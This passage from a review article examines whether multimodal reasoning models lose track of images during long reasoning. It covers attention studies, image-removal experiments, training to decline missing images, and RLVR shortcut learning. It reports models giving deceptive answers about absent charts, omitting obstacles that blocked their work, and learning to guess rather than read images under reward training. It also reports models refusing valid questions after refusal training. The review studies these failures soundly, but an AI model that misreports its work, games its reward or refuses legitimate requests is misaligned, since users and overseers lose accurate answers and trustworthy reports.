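| R1-OneVision-7B | 55.7% | 44.2% | 163 / 457 | 0.46 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | 63.3% | 50.4% | 110 / 435 | 0.52 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | 59.2% | 48.9% | 188 / 460 | 0.54 |
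| MM-Eureka-7B | 62.0% | 54.0% | 140 / 451 | 0.55 |
| MM-R1-7B | 60.3% | 54.0% | 140 / 430 | 0.57 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | 62.3% | 51.8% | 90 / 262 | 0.63 |

Ocean-R1-7B has the shortest traces and the highest RH-AUC, which fits this view. But ThinkLite-VL-7B has a lower RH-AUC than OpenVLThinker-7B, even though its traces are shorter and it scores higher on both perception and reasoning.

The rescaling step probably explains this. If it rescales each model separately, as the clustering of scores around 0.5 suggests, it removes the difference between a model whose perception falls by one point and a model whose perception falls by thirty. It can also hide the direction of the change. The area under a straight line is 0.5 whether perception falls from 1 to 0 or rises from 0 to 1 as reasoning rises from 0 to 1, so the raw curves are more informative than the score.

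### Tasks that step-by-step reasoning helps and harms

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Look Light, Think Heavy*. They gave 12 kinds of task to ordinary models such as Qwen2.5-VL, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling them once to answer directly and once to reason first. Reasoning first lowered average scores by 4.8 points on counting objects, 4.6 on visual grounding and 3.3 on questions that need outside knowledge. It raised them by 6.1 points on mathematics, 4.9 on comparing several images and 2.9 on science, and by less than 2 points on each of the other six tasks.

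"Visual grounding" here means drawing a box around a described object. Writing out a chain of thought is an odd way to find a box's coordinates, so some of this loss may have little to do with neglecting the image. One of the six tasks with small gains tests the account more directly. It uses questions from POPE and HallusionBench, which check for hallucination, and reasoning before answering raised accuracy on it by 1.1 points.

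Reasoning models don't always get worse at counting either. Jin and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with its reasoning version, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking, which gained 8.5 points on counting and 18.0 on mathematics but lost 8.3 on spatial reasoning and 1.3 on drawing boxes. Among five open reasoning models, the average change across all the tasks ranged from −2.3 to +1.6 points. Longer reasoning affects different models differently, so length alone cannot explain these changes.

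To find out where reasoning goes wrong, the team had o4-mini split mathematical and logical problems into smaller questions. Some required the image, such as how two triangles in a diagram are related, while others required only text, such as solving the resulting equation. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual questions. In mathematics, a model's accuracy on the full problems also correlated more closely with its visual score (0.84) than with its textual score (0.70).

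This is good evidence that the visual steps are harder for these models, but it is not evidence that a long trace makes them harder, because the models answered each small question on its own. Poor vision from the start would produce the same gap.

Jin and colleagues also examined how often models reconsider what they have seen. They cut each trace into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark two kinds of reflection. Visual reflection includes remarks like "Let me double-check the image", and verbal reflection includes remarks like "Wait, my earlier assumption might be wrong". In reasoning models such as QVQ-72B-Preview, verbal reflection peaked in the middle of the trace, while visual reflection declined throughout.

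The instructions to GPT-4.1 weaken this result because they define visual reflection to include active descriptions of the picture, such as "There seems to be a red circle next to the box". A sensible solver describes a diagram before calculating, so such remarks would be expected to decline even in a perfectly grounded model.

In a follow-up test that is harder to dismiss, the team hid crucial parts of the images behind mosaics. The reasoning models wrote more reflections of both kinds but still seldom declined to answer, so they could express doubt about the picture without acting on it.

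### Attention to the part of the image that matters

Much of an image may be irrelevant to the question, so attention to the whole image is a crude measure. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) therefore measured attention to the relevant parts. They took 300 questions from each of MathVista, HallusionBench and MMMU-Pro, and two annotators drew boxes around every region containing information needed for the answer. Three open reasoning models, Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and GLM-4.6V-Flash, then answered the questions.

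A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer has its own attention weights. Only some layers concentrate on relevant regions. Raghu and Pandev used 100 separate images to find the layers whose attention best distinguished tokens inside a box from tokens outside it, and kept a block of six layers for each model. At a given point t in the response, they then computed

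V_t = attention from the current token to all image tokens, averaged over the six layers

A_t = the same sum, counting only the image tokens that overlap the boxes

They repeated this at seven points, from the first token of the trace to the last token of the answer. The table compares the first and last points.

| Model | Benchmark | Attention to the whole image, first → last | Loss, whole image | Loss, boxed evidence |
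|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | MathVista | 9.5% → 1.7% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | HallusionBench | 12.5% → 4.4% | 64.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | MMMU-Pro | 8.2% → 1.2% | 85.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MathVista | 11.5% → 1.5% | 86.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | HallusionBench | 17.2% → 3.8% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMMU-Pro | 9.9% → 0.9% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | MathVista | 13.3% → 4.3% | 67.5% | 68.7% |
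| GLM-4.6V-Flash | HallusionBench | 14.1% → 1.7% | 88.2% | 90.8% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | MMMU-Pro | 9.1% → 1.6% | 82.4% | 78.8% |

The boxed evidence lost more than half of its attention in all nine pairs of model and benchmark. (The paper's main text puts the smallest loss at 53.3%, which is what the rounded averages give. Its full table has 56.8%.)

Raghu and Pandev's figures suggest that this loss affects the whole image, although they describe it as specific to the evidence. The evidence and the whole image lost attention at almost the same rate, with a difference of less than four points in eight of the nine pairs. In both Qwen models, the boxed region's share of the remaining image attention rose on average. This pattern would be expected if the growing text diluted attention to everything in the image, but not if the models lost track of the relevant part.

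The study's more original finding is that losing attention to the image harms performance on some tasks but not others. For example, once a model has written down that a right-angled triangle has short sides of 3 and 4, it can calculate the third side without the diagram, but comparing two maps may require the images at every step.

To test this, Raghu and Pandev combined attention with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly prefers one. They fitted this equation for each model and benchmark:

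logit P(correct) = β₀ + β_E·E + β_V·V + β_EV·E·V + β_L·L

Here E is the average entropy of the response, V is the attention to the image accumulated over the trace, and L is the length of the response, each measured relative to its average. When a model is unusually confident and attends unusually little to the image, E and V are both negative, so their product is positive. A negative β_EV therefore means that such answers are wrong more often than the separate effects of confidence and attention would predict.

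On MMMU-Pro, β_EV was −0.41 for GLM-4.6V-Flash and −0.61 for Qwen3-VL-8B, both statistically significant. On MathVista, it was close to zero or slightly positive. In the raw error rates, confident answers with little visual attention were wrong 20% to 40% of the time on MMMU-Pro, compared with 0% to 6% for other confident answers, and were never wrong on MathVista. But these low-attention groups contained only two to eight answers each, so the equation is better evidence than the raw error rates.

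The two benchmarks also may not differ in the way the explanation requires. Raghu and Pandev treat MMMU-Pro as requiring sustained use of the image, but they did not measure whether it does. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 answered nearly half of the MMMU-Pro questions without any image. Even if the difference between the benchmarks is real, it may have another cause, such as the difficulty of the questions.

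The practical test was a "vision veto". A monitor first accepts the 90% of answers with the lowest entropy. It then rejects the 5% of those with the least attention to the image, and relaxes the entropy limit until it again accepts 90% of answers. If low attention to the image predicts errors, the accepted answers should contain fewer errors than those accepted on entropy alone.

The largest improvement was 1.9 percentage points, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on MMMU-Pro. On MathVista, the veto increased errors by 1.2 to 1.9 points. In 18 tests that set up the monitor on one benchmark and applied it to another, it helped in 6 and hurt in 12.

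Raghu and Pandev write that the sign of β_EV perfectly predicts whether the veto helps. Even if true, this would be less impressive than it sounds, because they estimated β_EV on the same benchmarks they used to test the veto. The claim may also be false. They list improvements for three pairs of model and benchmark. If each pair accounts for two tests, one for each of the other benchmarks, then these pairs account for all six successes, and the veto failed for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU-Pro, where β_EV was most strongly negative.

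### Cutting off the image partway through

Raghu and Pandev acknowledge that they measured attention, not its causal influence. Low attention to the image late in a trace could be harmless because the model may already have written down what it needs. The model could also draw on the question's tokens, which carry information from the image because the model processed them after the image and stored the results.

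One way to test for causation is to remove the image while the model is reasoning. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) describes an early version of this test. The researchers divided normal reasoning traces into eighths, kept the opening portion of each trace, removed the image and had the model finish from the text alone. Removing the image midway reduced accuracy only slightly, according to a summary in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the model had forgotten the image, but the same result would occur if the reasoning text already contained the visual information the model needed.

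Sammani and Deligiannis ran a larger test on their eight open models. At a chosen step, they deleted the stored image tokens from every layer, so no later token could attend to them. When the step was well chosen, this removed up to 59% of all input tokens with only a very small drop in accuracy. On video benchmarks, they could remove up to 65% without affecting performance. For these models and tasks, the late decline in attention to the image evidently did little harm.

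Osaka and colleagues asked what determines when a model can do without the image. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-32B and repeated several experiments on InternVL3-14B. Their method, attention knockout, blocks all attention to the image tokens from a chosen point onward and leaves everything else unchanged. The knockout loss is accuracy without the block minus accuracy with it.

In one task, the model counted the objects of a given colour in a simple artificial scene, reasoning in at most 120 words. Blocking the image after 32 tokens caused about two thirds as much loss as blocking it at the start of the answer, and blocking it after 64 tokens caused little loss. On counting questions about real photographs, blocking the image caused little loss after only 32 tokens.

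The content of the text mattered more than its length. When the prompt listed every object's attributes but not the count, blocking the image did not reduce accuracy at any point. A list without the colours did not have this effect, and neither did unrelated text of similar length. The model's own writing had a similar effect to the full list. Before the model had stated the colours it needed, blocking the image reduced accuracy, and substituting the stored contents of a different image shifted the answer towards the count in that image. Both effects were smaller after the model had stated the colours.

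These results identify a more specific risk than a general decline in attention. A reasoning trace can replace the image only for the details it contains. Osaka and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly says a yellow star is in the lower left of a picture. If the next question is how many green objects are in that quarter, the first answer doesn't help because it didn't mention the other objects' colours. The same difficulty can arise within a long problem when a late step depends on a detail that the early description left out.

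The experiments also partly conflict with the view that longer reasoning draws models away from the image. When the models answered directly, blocking attention to the image during the answer made no difference, as long as the question's tokens had been able to attend to it. When the models reasoned step by step, the same block reduced accuracy, so reasoning made them use the image for longer. However, these were ordinary models instructed to reason about simple counting questions, and the result may not carry over to reasoning models that write thousands of tokens.

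None of the studies of this view tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Outside researchers cannot read the attention weights of closed models or block their attention, but they could vary the amount of reasoning and compare the number of visual errors.

### Putting the image back

Deletion experiments can show that a model makes little use of the image late in its reasoning trace, but they cannot show whether using it more would help. If a model makes mistakes because it neglects the image at that stage, deleting the image will change very little. Testing whether more use would help requires restoring attention to the image and counting the errors.

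*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports two ways to draw a model's attention back to the image during reasoning. One inserts the image again at regular intervals in the reasoning trace, and the other inserts a sentence such as "I have to look back". Both caused an immediate jump in attention to the image and reduced the loss of accuracy that came with longer reasoning. Repeating the image worked better and beat ordinary reasoning by about 1.5%.

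The paper concludes that visual forgetting is the fundamental reason reasoning falls short of its potential on such tasks. A gain of 1.5% is too small to support that conclusion. Some of the gain could also come from the interruption, which gives the model a chance to start afresh. Inserting an unrelated picture at the same points would separate this effect from the effect of repeating the image. *Remember-R1* (2026) also notes that putting the image back into the text means each answer takes more computation to generate.

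Ma and colleagues offer a better comparison because they set methods that strengthen the use of the image against a rival explanation. They argue that declining attention is an old problem in vision-language models, so it cannot be what distinguishes reasoning models. They think hallucinations arise mainly in "divergent thinking", the steps where a model moves from what it sees to what it associates with it. GPT-5 labelled the steps in traces from R1-Onevision-7B, and three annotators checked the labels. Divergent steps had about five times the hallucination rate of other steps. The labels may be partly circular, since a step that strays from the image is more likely to be labelled divergent.

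The team then tried three remedies on another open model, PixelReasoner-7B, applying each only during divergent steps. Without any remedy, 22.0% of the model's image descriptions mentioned an object that was not there. PAI, which increases attention to the image, reduced this to 19.6%. MemVR, which feeds visual information back into the model, reduced it to 19.1%. The team's own method, which makes the model less likely to choose words for which the image tokens give an uncertain signal, reduced it to 15.4%. Accuracy on MathVista rose slightly with all three, from 62.6% to between 63.2% and 64.0%.

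Strengthening the model's use of the image removed between 11% and 13% of the faulty descriptions, which is causal evidence that weak use of the image contributes to hallucination. The result also suggests that weak attention to the image is not the main cause, at least in this model, though a more effective way of restoring attention might remove more of them.

Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, also find that errors cluster, but they connect the clusters to attention. In traces on questions from RealWorldQA and MathVista, over 70% of errors came immediately after turning points where the model was very uncertain, often marked by words like "However". Attention to the image was unusually weak at those points. Problems also get difficult at turning points, so the difficulty may cause both the weak attention and the errors. Still, brief lapses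 in attention at difficult moments would fit the deletion results better than a steady decline, because the model could then write most of a trace correctly without the image.

The two studies that examined phrases about rechecking the image reached different results about their effect on attention. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, inserting a sentence about looking back immediately raised attention to the image. Qian and colleagues found that attention to the image did not recover when models wrote reflective remarks themselves. The results may differ because of the models, or because researchers supplied the words in one study and models wrote them in the other. Until the reason is known, a remark such as "let me check the image again" is weak evidence that the model has used the image again.

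## The view that the gap comes from training choices and is closing

The most optimistic view is that models give ungrounded answers mainly because their training encouraged them to, and that better training and tools are making such answers rarer. The evidence is strongest for missing images, where a change in training can make a model far more likely to say that there is no image. There is much less evidence that these changes make models read the images they do receive more carefully.

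### What ordinary training leaves out

Ordinary training shows a model each question together with the image it is about. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* writes the quantity that training tries to reduce as

L = E[−log p(A | Q, V)]

where Q is the question, V its image, A the correct answer, p the probability the model gives to that answer, and E an average over the training data. Blank, missing and mismatched images never enter this average. A model could therefore reach the lowest possible L and still respond to a blank image in any way at all, including with an invented description. This explains why ordinary training doesn't correct such descriptions. It doesn't explain why models produce them in the first place, when they could ask for the image.

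If the omission is the problem, adding the missing cases should help. The paper's method has two stages. The first trains the connector to match each question with its own image rather than with wrong ones. The second shows the model every question four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The target is the correct answer the first time and a refusal the other three times:

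L₂ = ¼ (L_right + L_black + L_same field + L_other field)

Because the question stays the same, only the image can tell the model whether to answer.

The team ran this training 15 times on ten open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. The share of questions with a black or wrong image that the models gave unsupported answers to fell from between 45% and 88% before training to between 3% and 18% afterwards. On MMStar, a general benchmark not used in the training, one model's rate fell from 38% to 5%, and its accuracy with the right images stayed within one point. Training on refusals in general did not have this effect, so the improvement seems to come from the black and wrong images. However, the main test used the same three kinds of bad image as the training, and the models might still invent answers when a picture is half-loaded or unreadable.

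The trained models also refused some questions that came with the right image. Across four runs on one model that differed only in random seed, the refusal rate on these questions ranged from 3.5% to 25%. Three quarters of the second-stage examples called for a refusal, which may have made the models refuse too often.

A company might send such a model 1,000 questions about scanned invoices, ten of which arrive with a blank page or the wrong invoice. If training cuts the rate of unsupported answers from 60% to 10%, the company avoids about five invented answers but receives between 35 and 248 needless refusals. That may still be a good trade, since a refusal is easier to notice than an invented total.

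### GPT-5 and the missing charts

More than a year earlier, OpenAI had tried a similar idea on a commercial model. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarding it for admitting this. Some coding tasks needed network access that the model didn't have, and some tools returned errors. In other tasks, the trainers removed something the request depended on, such as the image that a question was about.

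OpenAI then compared the model with its predecessor, o3. Most of the tests measured deception, which the company defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions with the images removed, deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Web browsing with broken tools, deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle, deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
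| Unanswerable questions that the model declined (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

The chart questions come from CharXiv, a benchmark of charts from scientific papers. The rate of invented answers fell from 87% for o3 to 9% for its successor, GPT-5, which is hard to explain if such answers are an unavoidable result of joining a language model to a vision encoder. Other things also changed between the two models, but the training targeted this failure directly and probably accounts for most of the drop.

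The last row of the table is less encouraging. The model improved by only nine points on AbstentionBench, an outside collection of questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. The other three tests closely resemble the training tasks. AbstentionBench may be harder, but the pattern would also fit a model that had learned to handle the situations it practised without getting much better at noticing missing information in general.

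### Why Phantom-0 gave a different result

Seven months later, Asadi and colleagues tested frontier models, including GPT-5, on Phantom-0, their set of questions with no images attached. They reported an average mirage rate above 60% for every model, although the paper's text does not give GPT-5's rate separately. The two tests differ in several ways.

| | OpenAI's chart test | Phantom-0 |
|---|---|---|
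| Model | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with some runs set to no reasoning |
| Questions | An existing chart benchmark | 200 new questions in 20 categories |
| Prompt | Not described | The bare question, sometimes with "Answer based on the image." |
| What counts as a failure | A response classified as deceptive | Any response that mentions neither a missing image nor uncertainty |

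Reasoning could account for part of the difference. The card describes the new training only for gpt-5-thinking, so a version that answers without reasoning first may have benefited less.

The scoring also makes Phantom-0 stricter. An empty reply would count as a mirage, as would a general explanation that describes no picture. The instructions to the judge are also inconsistent. They first refer to any uncertainty, but the final question is only whether the response mentions a missing image or the need for one, so a hedged guess could count as a mirage.

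Scoring is unlikely to explain most of the gap, though. OpenAI's classifier flagged 87% of o3's responses, so it evidently catches invented answers when they are common. Some of GPT-5's replies on Phantom-0 would also count as mirages under any scoring standard. When the team asked it to interpret a chest X-ray without attaching one, it wrote a structured report on the heart, lungs and pleura and concluded there was no acute abnormality.

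Both results can be right, because GPT-5 may have learned to report a missing chart but still describe a missing X-ray, or it may report missing images only when it reasons first. Running gpt-5-thinking on Phantom-0 and scoring the replies by both methods would settle much of the question. Until then, the 9% figure is good evidence about missing charts but weak evidence about missing images in general. Asadi and colleagues also found that newer versions of a model can have higher mirage rates than older ones, which is a reason not to assume steady progress.

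### School mathematics problems without their figures

A test of o3 on school mathematics shows how much the prompt can matter. In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan used 376 grade 6 to 8 problems whose figures contain information needed for the answer. Six models from 2024 and 2025 attempted each problem three times with the figure and three times without it. The prompt asked for a structured response and told the models that, if information was missing, they should mark the problem as unsolvable and list what they needed.

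| Model | Reasoning model | Declined without figure | Declined with figure | Solved with figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 97.7% | 15.6% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o | No | 96.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% |
| Grok 2 Vision | No | 95.4% | 6.7% | 34.0% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 98.9% | 31.7% | 40.2% |
| o3 | Yes | 97.6% | 19.1% | 52.4% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 96.1% | 10.7% | 57.7% |

"Solved" means that the model was right on at least two of its three attempts.

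OpenAI had found that o3 gave deceptive responses to 87% of chart questions without their images. Here it attempted an answer in only 27 of 1,128 runs. The tasks differ, and a geometry problem with no measurements may look more obviously incomplete than a question about a chart. But the contrast suggests that o3 could often detect a missing image and that the prompt strongly affected whether it reported it. This supports the optimistic view, because teaching a model to report a problem it can already detect is easier than teaching it to detect one. It also means that the refusal rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations, where the model has no explicit option to report a missing image.

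The models sometimes ticked the box even when they had the figure. Grok 4 declined most often both with and without the figure, and with it, declined in almost a third of runs. It may have been unable to read the figure in some of those runs, but part of its near-perfect result without figures may come from a general tendency to decline. Grok 2 Vision declined slightly less often without the figure, but its behaviour depended more on whether the figure was there.

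When o3 did answer without a figure, it sometimes assumed a simpler picture. One problem was to find the perimeter of a wire frame around an 8-by-10-inch rectangle. In the figure, the wire forms a row of semicircular bumps, and the correct answer is 62.8. Without the figure, o3 treated the frame as a plain rectangle and answered 36.

When given the figures, the three reasoning models solved 12.8 percentage points more of the problems on average than the other three. Croteau and Heffernan found no statistically reliable difference, but their test could not have produced a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. It compares the actual grouping of the six models with every other way of dividing them into two groups of three. There are only 20 groupings in total, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1.

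They also examined 68 problems that at least one reasoning model solved in at least one run and no non-reasoning model solved. For each problem, they compared one successful response with one failed response. The failed response misread the figure in 58 cases and the successful one in 15, so more than a fifth of these correct answers came with a misreading. The researchers chose these problems because the two groups of models differed on them, so the share may not hold for the whole set.

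### Step-by-step reasoning in medicine

In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons across 11 models and seven tasks. The models included GPT-4o, o3-mini and the medical model MedAlpaca. If longer reasoning were itself a major cause of invented claims, asking for more of it should usually have increased them.

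None of the seven tasks uses an image. In three of them, models judge whether a suggested answer is correct, recognise that every option is wrong, or identify a nonsensical medical question. The other four ask models to match published medical articles with their titles and web links. "Hallucination" also has a broader meaning here than in work on images. The score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts a quarter of a point for any wrong one. The 86.4% figure is evidence that reasoning helps models answer medical questions in text, but it is not direct evidence about whether a long reasoning trace makes a model attend less to a scan.

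The paper does describe one approach designed for images, Chain-of-Medical-Thought, which another group developed. It breaks an X-ray report into a series of questions about the type of image, the organs, their size and any abnormalities before asking for an overall impression. This could help because, as Osaka and colleagues' experiments suggest, a trace can stand in for the image only if it already contains the relevant details.

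### Tools for inspecting images

Image tools let a model look at the image again while it is reasoning. With a zoom tool, the process usually has four steps:

1. The model writes a request that includes the coordinates of a rectangle in the image.
2. A program crops that rectangle and enlarges it.
3. The encoder turns the enlarged crop into new image tokens.
4. The new tokens join the sequence, and the model continues reasoning.

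A distant road sign might cover only one or two of the encoder's squares in the original photograph but hundreds in the enlarged crop. A model that can run code can also rotate a page, increase the contrast, draw guide lines or measure a distance in pixels, and the program returns a new picture or a number.

*From Illusion to Intention* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several open models that use zoom tools. The table shows some of the results, given as accuracy or benchmark scores out of 100. All five models have 7 billion parameters, and ViRL is the team's own model.

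| Model | V\* (small details) | HRBench-4K (large images) | POPE (hallucination) | VLind (language priors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no zoom | 71.4 | 69.2 | 86.6 | 67.4 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.3 | 72.8 | 87.1 | 68.8 |
| Chain-of-Focus | 88.0 | 70.5 | 88.4 | 68.3 |
| DeepEyes | 88.9 | 73.1 | 87.7 | 70.0 |
| ViRL | 90.1 | 75.3 | 88.7 | 76.1 |

The gains are largest on tasks where a model has to find something small. Compared with Qwen2.5-VL, the three earlier zoom models scored 13 to 18 points higher on V\*, but less than 2 points higher on POPE and less than 3 higher on VLind. Zooming helps when a model can't make out a detail, but it helps less when the model infers a baseball glove from the presence of a baseball field.

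Zooming may not account for most of the improvement on V\*. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL without rewarding accurate zooms, the model almost stopped zooming but still reached 87.6%, compared with 90.4% for the full method. Training alone therefore accounts for about 16 of the 19 points gained. Visual Sketchpad provides better evidence that the tools themselves help, because it gives tools to an existing model without further training. It raised GPT-4o's score on V\* from 45.0% to 80.4%.

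Zooming in also doesn't guarantee that a model looks at the right place. To measure this, the team marked the part of each image that contained the evidence and calculated

zoom accuracy = area of the evidence inside the crop / total area of the evidence

DeepEyes answered 89.1% of the V\* questions correctly, but its zoom accuracy was 57%, even though the measure is lenient: a crop of the entire picture would score 100% without enlarging anything. The paper also shows examples of models zooming into "irrelevant or non-existent regions" and then describing things that were not there, though it does not report how often this happens. Readers could easily mistake a zoom in a trace for proof that the model checked its answer.

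ViRL's training rewards the zoom as well as the answer. Let u be the overlap between the crop and the marked evidence, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. The reward for a zoom is

R = R₀ × sign(u − h) + η × ⌊max(0, u − h) / Δ⌋

The first term adds R₀ when the overlap exceeds a threshold h and subtracts it when the overlap falls short. The second adds η for every further improvement of Δ. With this scheme, zoom accuracy rose from 28.2% in the base model to 87.3%, and the average number of zooms per question fell from 2.65 to 1.04. ViRL also had the best VLind score of the five models, nearly 9 points above Qwen2.5-VL. This is some of the better evidence that training can improve how a model uses an image it is given. However, the result comes from one small model, and the method needs data in which someone has marked the visual evidence.

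Developers can also put the check outside the model. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study of heart images in which a controlling program compares each model's response with the same model's response without the image. If the two barely differ, the response is suspect. The individual models still produced mirages, but the combined system's mirage rate fell to zero with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. However, every question requires several extra calls to the models.

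### The newest models

None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. OpenAI has continued to monitor this kind of problem, checking GPT-5.4 Thinking for the deceptive behaviours described in the GPT-5 card. The closest evidence on image use is that GPT-6 Astra could answer very few of the questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* without the images and videos, but this does not show how often the model reports that an image is missing.

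*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) provides some evidence against this view. It reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The tests involved files rather than images, so they don't directly measure visual grounding. But OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit when an input is missing, and these results show that a later model can get worse at this.

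## Whether rewarding correct answers weakens the use of the image

Most open reasoning models are trained with RLVR, which rewards a correct final answer however the model reached it. If training choices cause the gap between reasoning and grounding, this reward is an obvious candidate. The experiments, nearly all on small open models, show that RLVR can weaken the use of the image when a model can answer the training questions without it, but can strengthen that use when correct answers require the image.

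### Why a guess can beat a careful reading

Most of these experiments use a form of RLVR called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the model's attempts at the same question with one another. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, give the formula that turns each attempt's reward R (1 or 0) into an "advantage":

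A = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes every token of an attempt more probable when A is positive and less probable when A is negative.

Suppose a model answers the question "Is there a fracture?" eight times. Four times, it bases its answer on the X-ray, which it misreads once. The other four times, it answers "yes" because that is the usual answer in the training data.

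| X-ray | Correct readings | Correct guesses | A if correct | A if wrong | Average A, readings | Average A, guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | +0.38 | −2.65 | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| No fracture | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | +1.29 | −0.77 | +0.77 | −0.77 |

Training favours guessing on X-rays with a fracture and favours reading, about twice as strongly, on those without. If a share s of the training X-rays show a fracture, the average advantage of reading is 0.77(1 − s) − 0.38s, which turns negative once s passes about 0.67. At s = 0.7, reading is right 75% of the time and guessing 70%, yet training still favours guessing, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to a rare failure in a group that otherwise succeeded.

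In real attempts, a model can also combine reading the image with guessing. The example shows that the reward allows a model to come to rely less on the image, but whether this happens depends on the questions.

### Three versions of one medical model

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar and colleagues tested for this effect in three versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One had no medical training, another was trained with RLVR on about 23,000 medical questions without images, and the third was trained with RLVR on questions with images from PMC-VQA, a dataset of varied medical images. Each version answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: PathVQA (microscope images of tissue), PMC-VQA, and the radiology benchmarks SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Every question was asked three times, with its real image, a grey image and a shuffled image.

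| Average over four benchmarks | No medical training | RLVR without images | RLVR with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with real images | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Visual reliance score | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Right only with the real image | 26.8% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Right only with the shuffled image | 14.0% | 16.5% | 13.3% |

RLVR with images raised accuracy by 2.3 points and lowered image sensitivity by 8.4. Surprisingly, training with images made answers depend less on them.

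The evidence is stronger for the fall in sensitivity than for the rise in accuracy. Sensitivity fell on all four benchmarks, and the fall is about 2.4 standard errors even if one treats the two sets of 400 answers as independent samples. The rise in accuracy could be chance, since Zafar and colleagues report in a follow-up paper that its confidence interval includes zero.

The clearest sign of a shortcut is on PMC-VQA. RLVR with images raised accuracy by 7 points when the model saw the real images (from 50% to 57%), but by 19 points when it saw grey images (from 29% to 48%) or shuffled ones (from 25% to 44%). The model had trained on PMC-VQA questions, and its accuracy with grey images stayed the same or fell on the other three benchmarks. It had evidently learned regularities in the wording of PMC-VQA's questions and options.

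The VQA-RAD results are harder to interpret because RLVR with images lowered image sensitivity from 43% to 29% but raised the visual reliance score from 0.09 to 0.17. The team attributes the higher score to better matching of text patterns. But that should also improve accuracy with grey and shuffled images, which barely changed (44% before and after with grey images, 45% to 46% with shuffled ones). Accuracy with the real images rose from 54% to 63%. The scores also imply that the trained version answered correctly with a shuffled image but incorrectly with the real one on at most 6 of the 100 questions, compared with at most 17 for the untrained version. The trained version may have changed its answers arbitrarily less often, in which case lower sensitivity on this benchmark would not mean weaker grounding.

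Two other claims in the paper are weaker than they look. On PathVQA, the version trained without images scored 56% with the real images and 65% with shuffled ones, which the paper calls reverse dependence. The difference, a visual reliance score of −0.09, has a confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.05. The intervals for the other two versions also include zero, so 100 questions were too few to tell whether any version benefited from PathVQA's images. The paper also stresses that the model trained by RLVR without images kept 81% of its VQA-RAD accuracy when the images were grey, but the untrained version also kept 81%.

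It is also unclear what the shuffled images were. *Beyond Accuracy* describes them as images from other questions. The follow-up reports the same figures for the same three versions, but describes the shuffled images as rearranged patches of the originals. One description must be wrong. If the follow-up is right, more of the unchanged answers were justified, because a rearranged image keeps its colours and textures.

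### The hallucinated visual reasoning rate

*Beyond Accuracy* also introduced the hallucinated visual reasoning rate, which is the share of responses where the reasoning trace makes a visual claim and the answer is the same with the real and the shuffled image. A visual claim uses the language of observation, such as "shows" or "irregular", and adds something the question did not mention.

| Version | Traces with a visual claim | Hallucinated visual reasoning rate | Unchanged answers among traces with a claim | Unchanged answers overall |
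|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 68% | 38% | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| RLVR without images | 74% | 40% | 53.4% | 50.0% |
| RLVR with images | 70% | 43% | 60.9% | 60.2% |

The rate is a share of all responses. *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, Cohere Labs Community's article about the study, instead presents 38% to 43% as the share of visual claims that made no difference to the answer. The actual share of such claims is in the fourth column and is considerably higher.

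The last two columns are nearly equal, so a trace that describes the image is no evidence that the answer depended on the image. For the same reason, the new rate adds little information beyond image sensitivity. For the version trained with images, multiplying 70% by 60.2% gives 42%, almost exactly the reported rate.
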